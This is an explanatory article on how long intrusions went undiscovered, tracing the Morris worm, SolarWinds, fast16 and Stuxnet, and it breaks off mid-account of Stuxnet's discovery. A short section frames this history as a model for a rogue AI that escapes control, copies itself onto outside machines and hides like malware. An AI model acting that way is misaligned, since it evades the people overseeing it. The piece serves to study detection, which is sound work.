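# How long malware and intrusions went undiscovered, from the Morris worm to SolarWinds, and what this means for detecting rogue AI

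## How the delay in discovering an intrusion is measured

The discovery lag of a computer intrusion is the time from its start until someone recognises it as an intrusion. For malware, software written to spy on, damage or take over computers, the lag starts at release. These lags vary widely. Administrators noticed the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread over the early internet in November 1988, on the evening of its release. A sabotage program named fast16 carries build dates from the summer of 2005, and the first public explanation of it, SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026), came almost twenty-one years later.

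Some of that contrast comes from the programs themselves. The Morris worm swamped the machines it reached, while fast16 was written to stay hidden. But some of it depends on what counts as discovery. The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked US National Security Agency files that included the name in a list, and whoever wrote that list knew of the program earlier. The delay is twenty-one years, twelve years, or something shorter, depending on whose knowledge counts as discovery. The same problem arises in estimating how long an AI system could run outside human control before people noticed.

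### The basic terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. A backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder return to a system. Intruders send orders to their malware, and receive data from it, through a command-and-control server, which they usually disguise. An early version of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, had four such servers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that all four displayed the front page of the same supposed advertising agency.

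A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a fix. Such attacks are common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated that exploitation now comes, on average, seven days before the fix. Kutscher runs the consulting arm of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins.

In a supply-chain compromise, attackers reach their victims through trusted software from a supplier. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies the term to the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network-management software many federal agencies used. Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in the company's updates, so customers who installed the updates also installed the backdoor.

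Investigators of an intrusion depend on telemetry, the records that computers and security tools send to the people who monitor them. After the SolarWinds attack, six federal agencies told auditors that they could not generate and keep enough telemetry to determine what had happened on their networks (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022).

### From start to disclosure

The history of an intrusion has six points that matter for measuring delay.

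- The start is the moment an intruder first gets into a system, or the release of the malware.
- The first trace is the earliest sign of the intrusion in any record, such as a line in a log of network connections. Usually nobody reads it at the time.
- First notice is the moment someone sees an effect of the intrusion, whether or not they read it correctly.
- Recognition comes when someone concludes that a hostile or runaway program is at work. The observation that leads directly to this conclusion is the trigger.
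- Understanding means knowing how the program spreads, what it does and how far it has reached.
- Public disclosure is the first published account.

The last two can come in either order. For example, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published its account of fast16 while it still could not identify all the software the program tampers with.

Professional incident records divide some of the time more finely. The STIX Project's standard format for exchanging threat information has fields for nine dates in a single incident: first malicious action, initial compromise, first theft of data, discovery, opening of the case, containment, restoration, reporting and closure. VCDB, an incident database that Verizon maintains, has one field for the time from compromise to discovery by the victim and another for the time to containment. The units run from seconds to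 years, and "never" and "unknown" are also allowed. But neither scheme has a field for first notice. If an employee saw something odd and explained it away, that mistake is recorded only if the people involved describe it afterwards.

The measured delay can depend heavily on the choice of start and end points. In an invented example, an intruder breaks into a small company's file server through a remote-access device that keeps no logs.

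| Date | What happens | Point on the timeline | Days since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The intruder installs a backdoor | Start | 0 |
| 9 March | The firewall logs a connection to an unfamiliar address | First trace | 6 |
| 20 April | Staff complain that the server is slow; a technician blames an old disk | First notice | 48 |
| 2 June | The antivirus program raises an alert; an administrator closes it as a false alarm | A second notice | 91 |
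| 14 September | A new employee sees large nightly transfers to the unfamiliar address and concludes that someone has broken in | Trigger and recognition | 195 |
| 30 October | Outside investigators establish how the intruder got in and what they took | Understanding | 241 |
| 1 December | The company tells its customers | Public disclosure | 273 |

The discovery lag is 195 days. The company could also truthfully say that it found the intruder 189 days after the first evidence, or that its security software raised an alert within 91 days. A critic could point out that staff could see an effect of the break-in for 147 days before anyone realised what it meant. Customers waited 273 days to be told. If the firewall had kept its logs for only 90 days, the log entry of 9 March would have been deleted by September. The earliest surviving evidence would then have been the antivirus alert of 2 June,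 and the investigators might have reported an intrusion of 104 days.

Security companies mostly publish dwell time, which Mandiant (2024) defines as the period an attacker is on a system, from compromise to detection. In practice, it is counted in days from the first evidence of a compromise in one victim's network to its detection there. Dwell times are often short; the median was 14 days in the 2025 investigations behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

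A short dwell time is compatible with a very long discovery lag. A worm that enters a thousand networks has one discovery lag but a separate dwell time in each network. If researchers publish a way to detect the worm after it has been spreading for five years, a company infected the day before publication may find it the next morning, giving a dwell time of one day. An intrusion that nobody ever finds has no recorded dwell time, so the statistics omit it.

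### Why start dates move backwards

The date an intrusion was discovered is usually easy to establish, because someone remembers the day or sent an email about it. Investigators have to reconstruct when it began. They start from whatever led to the discovery and work back through the surviving records. The earliest trace they find shows only that the intrusion had begun by then. Further evidence can move the estimated start earlier, but it moves later only if an early trace turns out to be forged or unrelated.

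SolarWinds revised its own estimate of when the intrusion began. In SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021 and named after the backdoor, chief executive Sudhakar Ramakrishna gave the start as September 2019. This was the earliest suspicious activity that the forensic teams had identified so far, and their investigations were still going on. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) repeated the September date in April. In May, Ramakrishna moved the date back to January 2019 because the company now believed it had found "very early recon activities" from that month, according to Tucker (2021) in *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known*. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the January date and attributes it to the chief executive.

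The discovery date did not change: SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020. The delay was a little under ten months if counted from 20 February 2020, when the backdoor began to go into the company's software releases, fifteen months if counted from September 2019, and twenty-three months if counted from January 2019.

It is also not quite clear what happened in January 2019. Tucker wrote that the hackers were in the company's system by then, whereas Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021) reported that they began probing its network that month. Probing can mean looking for a way in from outside. If it meant that here, January 2019 is the date of the first hostile act, and the break-in came later. The STIX Project's format has separate entries for these two events. So part of the revision may be a change in what the company counted as the start.

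The evidence of when an intrusion began often no longer exists. Mandiant found that intrusions using a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. On the day of discovery, those logs would cover less than the last quarter of a 393-day intrusion and would not include the break-in. Some intruders also wipe logs and alter the dates on files. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence they could collect after the SolarWinds attack. Lost or altered evidence tends to make published delays too short.

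### What each kind of date is evidence of

When logs are missing, investigators turn to dates attached to the malware itself or to the servers behind it.

A compile timestamp is a number that the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, writes into the finished file. In Windows programs, it is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If the timestamp is genuine, it shows when that build was made, but it is not evidence that anyone ever used the program.

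Many of these timestamps are not genuine, and some are not dates at all. Microsoft's *Why are the module timestamps in Windows 10 so nonsensical?* (2018) explains that the company now fills the field in Windows files with a hash, a number computed from the file's contents, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a malware sample with a compile date of 7 p.m. on 31 December 1969 in US Eastern time. That is midnight on 1 January 1970 in Greenwich, which is stored as zero seconds and so suggests an empty field. Between October 2020 and May 2025, MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware, counted 9,173 sightings of files with compile dates in the future.

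A compile timestamp therefore needs other evidence to support it, and fast16 has some. Its three main components have build dates of 6 June, 19 July and 30 August 2005, a plausible spread for one project. SentinelLABS also notes that a driver of that age will not run on Windows 7 or later. A forger could have faked the dates, but would have had little reason to build malware for obsolete computers.

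The dates that an operating system keeps for each file are easy to falsify, so they may not show when malware arrived on a disk. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) describes malware that copies its creation date from a genuine Windows component when it installs itself, and gives its driver the dates of another. An investigator who sorted the disk by date would find the malware among files that came with the computer. Investigators can sometimes detect false dates by comparing them with other Windows records, such as event logs.

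Domain registration dates are harder to fake, since a registrar outside the intruders' control records them. But they show when the intruders were preparing, which may be before they broke in. The same is true of setup dates for the servers behind the domains. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had evidence that the SolarWinds attackers set up command-and-control infrastructure as early as August 2019, a month before the start date SolarWinds first gave. That is a reason to doubt that the intrusion began in September, but not proof that it began earlier, because the attackers could have set up the servers before breaking in.

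An upload date comes from a service such as VirusTotal, which runs submitted files through many antivirus engines and keeps them for researchers. It is the most reliable of these dates because the service records it, and it shows that the file existed by that day and somebody had a copy. The uploader may have been a worried victim, an automated tool or the malware's author checking whether antivirus programs would catch it, so an upload does not show that a defender had recognized the file as malicious. The main component of fast16 was on VirusTotal for nearly a decade, and even in 2026 only one engine flagged it, with limited confidence.

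For the oldest known version of Stuxnet, these kinds of evidence point to three different years. Most of its compile timestamps fall around 2001, but McDonald and colleagues set them aside as unreliable. Someone registered a domain for its command-and-control servers on 3 November 2005, and a public scanning service received the file on 15 November 2007. From these dates, McDonald and colleagues could conclude only that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development perhaps as early as November 2005.

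Researchers discovered Stuxnet in July 2010. The earliest version known at the time was from 2009, so the lag looked like roughly a year. Symantec later announced the discovery of an older version, which had been uploaded in November 2007. Counted from that upload, the lag is two years and eight months. If the program was already at work when its domain was registered, two years before the upload, the lag is four years and eight months.

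### Rogue AI and the comparison with malware

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and operators. In a mild case, it might take an unauthorised action on its developer's own machines. In the most severe case, it runs and copies itself on computers that its developers and operators do not control.

Past malware is the obvious comparison for rogue AI. A worm spreads without a person directing each step, as a self-copying AI system would. Both can also hide. For example, the malware fast16 checks a computer for traces of 18 security products before installing itself, and stops if it finds any. People can also mistake the effects of either for an ordinary fault, as the technician in the invented case mistook a backdoor for a worn-out disk.

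The same points on the timeline apply to a rogue AI, with small changes. The start is the system's first act outside its operators' control. Recognition is when someone concludes that a runaway program is at work. This could happen in stages. An administrator might spot the activity and correctly call it an intrusion, but spend weeks looking for a human hacker.

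## The Morris worm, 1988: noticed within hours, understood in days

On the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers at universities, companies, government laboratories and military sites, and no worm had attacked it before. By Friday, teams at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out what the worm did.

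The fullest accounts come from people who fought the worm. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes events at MIT, and *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) covers the University of Utah and Berkeley. Eugene Spafford, who wrote *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), was at Purdue University. Their times for the same event sometimes differ by exactly three hours, which suggests that someone mistook Pacific time for Eastern. The times below are Eastern.

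### Four ways into a machine

The worm ran only on Sun-3 workstations and Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, and only if they used a Berkeley version of Unix. It had two parts, a bootstrap and a main program. The bootstrap was 99 lines of source code that the MIT team called the "grappling hook". When a copy of the worm broke into a new machine, it sent over the bootstrap and made the machine compile and run it. The bootstrap then connected back to the attacking machine and fetched two versions of the main program, one for each kind of computer. Whichever version ran began looking for more machines to attack.

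The worm had four ways of gaining that foothold.

- Sendmail, the program that handled mail on these computers, had a debug command for testers. With debugging on, a sender could address a message to a program instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run the program with the message as its input. The worm mailed its bootstrap in this way. Several people had told Berkeley that the command was on by default, but the next release still had it on.
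- Fingerd answered requests for information about a machine's users. It read each request into a space of 512 bytes without checking the length, and the worm sent 536 bytes. The excess overwrote the address to which the program would return when it finished, so it jumped to instructions inside the request and opened a command shell for the worm. This attack, a buffer overflow, worked only on VAX machines. On a Sun it just crashed fingerd.
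- Any user could read the file of encrypted passwords. The worm encrypted its own guesses and compared the results, which left no failed logins in the security logs. It tried each user's names first, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the system's spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford's correspondents that such guessing quickly broke more than half of their passwords. The worm then tried each guessed password on other machines where the same person had an account.
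- Administrators and users could list trusted hosts, machines whose users could connect without a password. The worm read these lists and used the remote shell, a standard tool for running commands on another computer, to get into the machines that trusted its current host.

Morris also wrote the worm to be hard to see. It took the name of the ordinary Unix command shell and deleted its files from the disk after loading them into memory. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a new process, so that no single process built up enough running time to stand out. It did not delete or alter anyone's files.

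### Why infected machines slowed down

Morris designed the worm to keep to one copy per machine, which would help it stay hidden. A new copy checked whether another was already running. If it found one, a random choice determined which of the two would quit.

The worm checked whether a machine was already infected, but one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. A machine infected seventy times would therefore collect about ten such copies. Markoff (1988) explained in *The Computer Jam*, his New York Times account, that Morris expected a defender to block the worm by faking the signal of an existing infection, so he made some copies ignore it. Markoff gave the proportion as one in ten, but the analysts who read the code found one in seven.

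The check often failed even when a copy ran it. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could all fail to detect one another. A copy that lost the draw did not quit until it had gathered its lists of targets and tried the obvious passwords on every account. The check also worked less well as a machine became more overloaded, because the copies already there answered slowly and a new copy could stop waiting and carry on.

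According to Seeley's record, the worm infected the main computer science machine at Utah at 11:49pm. The load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 at 12:21am and 16 at 1:01am. At 1:06am the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the worms at 1:20am, but within 21 minutes reinfection had pushed the load to 27. After he shut the machine down and it came back up, the load reached 37 while he was still killing worms.

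Most administrators noticed the worm through this overload. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that the faulty check made the worm spread faster than its author expected, and that people noticed it "for that very reason". Markoff wrote that the rate would have had to be one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, for the worm to escape detection. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had built the original network, made a similar point within a week. In a memorandum filed with the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), they warned that small infections are harder to notice and that the author could have tuned the worm to cause less disruption.

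A quieter version of the worm would still have left evidence. The worm probed machines by opening a telnet (remote login) connection and immediately closing it, which left an error message in most systems' logs. At SRI International, a research institute in California, staff detected the worm from unusual commands and an excess of audit records. So somebody might have caught a quieter version, but probably not on the first night, and only at a site that kept such records and read them.

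### The night of 2 November

The earliest traces of the worm date from two weeks before the outbreak. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, later studied Cornell's mail logs and found tests of the sendmail attack from 19 to 28 October. Testing increased on 29 October. Myers believed that Morris was then trying to send the compiled program by mail, which could not work because the mail protocol carried only text. None of the accounts mentions anyone noticing the tests at the time.

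A machine at MIT's Media Lab also logged nine dropped telnet connections before the outbreak, between 26 October and the afternoon of 2 November. They were of the kind that the worm later produced in large numbers. Eichin and Rochlis assumed that these were accidents, but nobody could check because the log entries did not include the other machine's address.

Sources disagree about when the worm was released. Cornell logs show a test or launch at 5:01:59pm on 2 November and the infection of a second Cornell machine at 5:04pm. Markoff reported that Morris, sitting at Cornell, released the worm through a computer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The FBI's thirty-year retrospective, *The Morris Worm*, also places the release at MIT, at about 8:30pm. Seeley reports worm files on an MIT machine dated about 9pm. Spafford, citing Seeley, gives 6pm for the infection of the same machine,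 which may be the Pacific time mistaken for Eastern. The machine's login records might have helped, but the relevant part was missing by the time anyone looked, and someone may have removed it. A release from MIT between 8:30pm and 9pm best fits the first reports from outside Cornell, which date from about 9pm. The 5:02pm event would then have been a final test.

Stanford and the RAND Corporation were among the first sites hit. At 10:04pm the worm entered a gateway linking the Berkeley campus to the wider network, and Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load on it shortly afterwards. By 11:40pm the Berkeley staff had worked out the sendmail and remote-shell attacks and were turning services off. They had clearly recognized the attack by then, so the discovery lag was about three hours if the worm was released at 8:30pm, or a little under seven if it was released at 5:02pm.

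Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab saw the effects at about the same time as Berkeley, but he took the worm for "a local runaway program", an ordinary piece of software that had gone wrong. His group killed the stray processes, the machines seemed normal again, and everyone went out for dinner and ice cream. The diagnosis was sensible, since few administrators had heard of worms and the usual remedy appeared to have worked. Around midnight the group realised that the program was coming in through the mail. Eichin and Rochlis do not record what changed the group's mind. The mistake delayed the Media Lab by perhaps two hours.

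Outside the infected sites, hardly anyone knew yet. The first public warning came at 2:28am, when Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the Berkeley group that night, wrote to a mailing list for network specialists: "We are currently under attack from an Internet VIRUS." He named five sites and advised readers to turn off mail, finger and several other services. His warning came nearly three hours after Berkeley recognized the attack, but the proceedings of the post-mortem date it to 11:28pm, three hours too early, which makes the two events look almost simultaneous.

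More people saw signs of the worm in the following hours, and several explained them away. At about 4am Richard Basch, at MIT's Project Athena, saw the message "text table full" from one machine, a warning that a system table of running programs was full. There was only one message and he had coursework to finish, so he ignored it. When he came back at about 8am, he found many copies of the message and suspicious logins from accounts that should have been deleted long before.

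At 5:58am Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix. He explained how to disable sendmail's debug command and also suggested renaming the Unix compiler and linker. Renaming them was the stronger defense, because the worm had to compile and link itself on every new machine, however it got in.

At 7:30am, Spafford's machines at Purdue were so overloaded that he could not read his mail, which included Bostic's message. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 8:18am he read the message and forwarded it to more than thirty other administrators, most of whom had not yet heard about the worm.

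The monitoring centres for ARPANET, the research network, and MILNET, its military counterpart, learned of the attack from telephone calls early on Thursday, even though they received constant reports on the state of their networks. It was not unusual for a few computers to drop off, and the worm's traffic looked to the operators like "routine host activity". Individual administrators had an advantage over the operators because they knew how their own machines behaved on a normal evening.

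### The second hole

Bostic's first sendmail fix did not stop the worm, because it could still get in through fingerd. Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the fix on a VAX, and the worm got in again after they reconnected the machine. At 2:50pm on Thursday, Purdue found that patched machines had been reinfected, and Spafford posted a warning that the patch was not enough. He later complained that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known this for more than twelve hours without publicising it.

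Several people discovered the fingerd attack independently on Thursday, and most of their findings went astray.

| Time | Who knew | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:34am | Andy Sudduth, Harvard | His warning to the specialists' mailing list stuck at a mail relay |
| About 8am | Edward Wang, Berkeley | He wrote to a colleague, who did not see the message for some twelve hours |
| About 6pm | Ron Hoffmann, MIT | He and his colleagues telephoned Berkeley, which confirmed it |
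| About 6pm | Mike Spitzer and Mike Rowan, Purdue | A mail error kept their explanation on Purdue's own machines |
| 7:21pm | Liudvikas Bukys, University of Rochester | He posted a detailed description to a newsgroup |
| 10:18pm | Keith Bostic, Berkeley | He posted a corrected fingerd |

Hoffmann saw a login attempt from a machine that should have been immune because its debug command was off. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody", and finger was the only network service that used that name, so he concluded that the worm was getting in through finger. His colleagues doubted this at first because fingerd was a very short program and its files were unchanged. Bill Sommerfeld then guessed that the worm was overwriting a return address in memory. He tested the idea by writing a harmless attack, which sent back the word "Bozo!".

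Almost nineteen hours passed between the first written warning about fingerd and the published repair. Only part of that delay was technical, because Wang had solved the problem by early morning.

### Warnings that did not arrive

Sudduth knew about fingerd because Morris had telephoned him. In his anonymous message, he wrote that there might be a virus loose on the internet and gave three steps to stop it, covering fingerd, sendmail and the remote-execution service. Two days later he explained that he had stayed anonymous because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew.

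Sudduth's warning was the best information anyone outside Morris's circle could have had when it was sent, but it arrived so late that it was nearly useless. Administrators fighting the worm had shut down a relay between Harvard and the mailing list. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* gives the delay as about 26 hours, but the routing stamps printed beside it show that the message reached MIT at 5:59am on Saturday, just over fifty hours after Sudduth sent it. Seeley's estimate of almost two days for delivery to the mailing list matches the stamps. The MIT team first read the warning on Saturday afternoon, when they had already analyzed the whole program.

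Like the relay's administrators, many sites had turned off mail when they learned that the worm was using it. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still get in through fingerd and the password attacks, and the sites no longer received the messages that explained how to stop it. The shutdowns also blocked mail for other sites further along the route. The Media Lab announced at 3:10am that it would accept no outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Spafford's forwarded warning of 8:18am took until 9pm to reach the University of Maryland.

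Cutting every network connection did stop new infections from outside, so a site that only wanted to protect itself could reasonably choose it. But such a site then depended on the telephone, and few people knew whom to call. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which heard of the worm from the Department of Energy, received conflicting advice and did not get the first patch until Thursday evening. The two sites that exchanged code and finished the analysis, MIT and Berkeley, never disconnected.

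### The false trail to Berkeley

By 9pm on Thursday two MIT students, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, had decoded most of the text hidden inside the worm. They also found the network address of a Berkeley computer called ernie, which looked important because a worm that reported to a home machine might lead to its author. The MIT group telephoned Berkeley, but nobody there could explain the address. Some of the group then thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back.

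Tim Shepard, a graduate student, could check for traffic to ernie because he had recorded hundreds of megabytes of message headers on Thursday morning from a part of the network with infected machines. The recordings were on a computer that was still disconnected, so he went back to it around midnight. An hour or two later he reported that he had found no unusual traffic to ernie.

Nothing reached ernie because Morris had used the wrong kind of network connection. On average, one copy of the worm in fifteen tried to send ernie a single byte, but the byte never left the machine. A friend of Morris told Markoff that the signal was meant to make investigators think the worm came from Berkeley. Spafford says it is also possible that Morris intended to run a monitoring program on ernie later. The question took a few hours at most to settle because someone had already been recording the traffic.

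### Taking the program apart

The MIT group decided to decompile the worm, turning its machine code back into readable source code, after seeing it lead the 11pm news. They started in earnest after midnight. They could not yet rule out that the worm was damaging files or had left something behind to go off later. They also wanted to watch it run on an isolated pair of workstations, but first had to decompile enough to know how to start the program. They infected the target machine at 3:40am on Friday. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory set out a machine as bait on Thursday night but did not catch a copy until early on Saturday.

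According to the official chronology, MIT finished decompiling the worm at 5am on Friday and Berkeley finished at 9am. Both times are a little early. In MIT's own account, people were still working on routines through the morning, and Seeley describes the Berkeley version at 9am as "largely decompiled". At 3:36pm, less than two days after the first logged launch at Cornell, Ts'o announced that the two groups had completely disassembled the worm. Berkeley had a complete, commented source version on 11 November.

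The teams worked in unusually favourable conditions. They had the operating system's source code, and around forty Unix experts were due at Berkeley that Thursday for an annual workshop. Morris had also left many of the routines' original names in the program file, including "cracksome" for the password attack.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Nobody ever established how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, a tenth of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (GAO, 1989) repeated it with the word "reportedly", and the FBI's retrospective still gives it as an estimate.

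The estimate that the worm infected 6,000 machines began with a television interview on Thursday night. James Bruce and Jeff Schiller of MIT told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts, a number from a recent conference talk, and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis write that the infection rate "was a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% to the whole network and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

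Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor basis for estimating infections across the network, because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer and sites differed in how many they had. At SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found between a third and a half of them infected. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours, but no machine there was vulnerable. The DARPA memorandum put the total at more than a thousand by midnight on Wednesday. Spafford's range of 3,000 to 6,000 at the height of the attack also rests on estimates. The true number was probably in the thousands, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

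Most sites had removed the worm by the weekend, but some copies apparently survived. Monitoring equipment recorded infection attempts until early December.

### The post-mortem and the first response team

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought researchers and officials together to compare findings. More than 75 people took part according to the proceedings, or about 50 according to Spafford and Seeley. They agreed on eleven recommendations, including a coordination centre that administrators could reach at any hour, a way to send warnings by telephone if the network failed, and a method for checking that a supposed fix was genuine. They also asked for better training, because many operators had been unable to tell that a worm was attacking their systems. Participants recalled that during a German hacker's break-ins in 1986, some operators had refused to believe their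 systems had been broken into, even when told.

Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, doubted that all of this would work. They thought informal contacts had served well, with people telephoning and writing to those they already knew and trusted. The attendees accepted this and advised the government to stay on good terms with what they called the "old boy network".

DARPA set up the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first organisation of its kind. The FBI's account dates it to just days after the worm. Spafford instead credits a second incident, on 29 November, when an intruder broke into a MILNET machine and officials cut the links between the military and research networks, then described the disconnection as a test. But a Defense Department memorandum that officials cleared by telephone on 18 November already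 mentions a prototype centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so the plan seems to predate the second break-in, which may have hurried it along.

CERT's original charter covered only ARPANET and MILNET, and its staff expected other networks to form their own teams. In June 1989 GAO found that the internet as a whole still had no central point responsible for security, and recommended that the President's science adviser arrange for one.

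## Stuxnet: at work by 2007, found in 2010

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the Natanz Fuel Enrichment Plant in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Administrators noticed the Morris worm within hours because it overloaded their computers, but Stuxnet damaged centrifuges that often broke down anyway, while the control-room screens showed normal readings. One version was in circulation by November 2007, a little over two years after fast16's build dates. In June 2010, Sergey Ulasen of the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda became the first person known to have recognised Stuxnet as malware.

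News reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in a reference work from a NATO-affiliated research centre, notes that there is no concrete evidence of who wrote it.

### A plant where breakdowns were normal

Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, spent three years working out what the attack would have done to the plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Iran's IR-1 centrifuge as an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably, but could build centrifuges faster than they broke. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock.

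The plant's centrifuges ran in cascades of 164, each with 15 stages. To keep a cascade running when some of its centrifuges failed, Iran built an unusual protection system. Three valves could cut a vibrating centrifuge off from the pipes, and technicians then replaced it while the others kept spinning. If several centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in that stage rose, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess.

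A centrifuge that the system had cut off appeared on the operators' screens as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots are visible even in official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. An operator who saw a few more had little reason to suspect sabotage.

### Version 0.5: closing the valves

The oldest known version of Stuxnet, 0.5, attacked the Siemens S7-417 controllers that ran this protection system. A controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates valves or motors. Engineers program it from a Windows computer with Siemens software called Step 7, and version 0.5 spread through Step 7 project files. Before attacking, it checked whether the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors matched a pattern that fits the layout of Natanz.

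McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the code.

1. Stuxnet waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days.
2. It recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds.
3. It replayed this recording to the plant's own control program and closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each target cascade. The valves of the stage where gas enters stayed open, so gas flowed in but could not get out.
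4. It waited for the pressure to reach more than five times the expected value, or for a time limit of about two hours.
5. It opened most of the valves that serve whole stages, blocked any attempt to change settings for about seven minutes, then reset itself and began waiting again.

The plant's automatic alarms used the same readings as the operators, so the replay deceived both.

McDonald and colleagues thought the pressure could cause significant damage and even turn the gas solid. Langner agrees that solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but doubts that the attackers wanted this, because Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The code monitored pressure and the state of the centrifuges very closely, which suggests to him that the attackers meant to strain the rotors so that they failed early, often after the attack was over. His explanation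 fits the code better, since attackers who wanted a catastrophe could have just left the valves shut.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the valve attack worked. The attackers switched to another method in 2009, and McDonald and colleagues took this as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully achieved their goals. Langner says somebody may just have wanted to try something new.

### Versions 1.x: changing the speed

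The later versions attacked a different controller, the S7-315, which set the centrifuges' speed through frequency converters. These are power supplies whose output frequency determines how fast a motor turns. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes a cycle that repeated for as long as the infection lasted. Stuxnet first monitored the converters for about 13 days to check that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz in a 15-minute attack. After about 27 days of normal operation, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz and brought it back up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days, it repeated the high-speed attack and continued the cycle from there.

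The first attack sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600. The second slowed them almost to a stop, and on the way down and back up they passed through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. Together the attacks ran for about an hour in every two months. The protection system still worked, so it cut off broken centrifuges as usual. Langner describes the likely result for the engineers as "chasing a demon in the machine".

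Symantec and Langner disagree about how Stuxnet hid the speed attack from the monitoring software. Symantec wrote that Stuxnet recorded the normal frequencies and played them back. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the worm, and says that only the valve attack used a recording. In the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal values. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a screen showing those values would have looked right.

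Operators would have seen normal speeds in either case. But if Langner is correct, the speed attack was easier to detect, because an engineer with ordinary diagnostic tools could have noticed that the control program had stopped for up to an hour. Staff who took off their ear protection in the cascade hall could also have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow down together.

Stuxnet also hid the code it put on the controllers. It replaced the file that Step 7 uses to communicate with a controller, so an engineer who tried to view an infected block of code saw a clean copy.

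### The dates and the delays

The compile timestamps of the 1.x versions are more trustworthy than those of version 0.5. Symantec judged them accurate because they fit the infection times that Stuxnet stored in each copy of itself.

| Date | Event | Time until VirusBlokAda's report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers a domain for version 0.5's control servers | 4 years 7 months |
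| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits version 0.5 to a scanning service | 2 years 7 months |
| 22 June 2009 | The attackers compile version 1.001 and infect a first company within 12 hours | 360 days |
| 1 March 2010 | They compile version 1.100; first known infection on 23 March | 108 days |
| 14 April 2010 | They compile version 1.101; first known infection on 26 April | 64 days |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda reports the worm | 0 |
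| July 2010 | Microsoft, Siemens, other security companies and the press take it up | – |
| 26 February 2013 | Symantec announces version 0.5 | – |

Measured to July 2010, when the rest of the industry took notice, each lag is about a month longer.

The 2010 versions went undiscovered for at most 108 days. But Symantec didn't disclose version 0.5 until more than five years and three months after the sample was submitted, even though the security industry had known about Stuxnet for the last two years and eight months of that time.

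### The crashing computers

Eugene Kaspersky, the head of the Russian antivirus company that hired Ulasen in 2011, interviewed him about the discovery in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011). Ulasen says that VirusBlokAda's support staff told him about a customer in Iran whose computers kept crashing and restarting. He first suspected a faulty Windows configuration or a conflict between installed programs, and asked for a list of the software.

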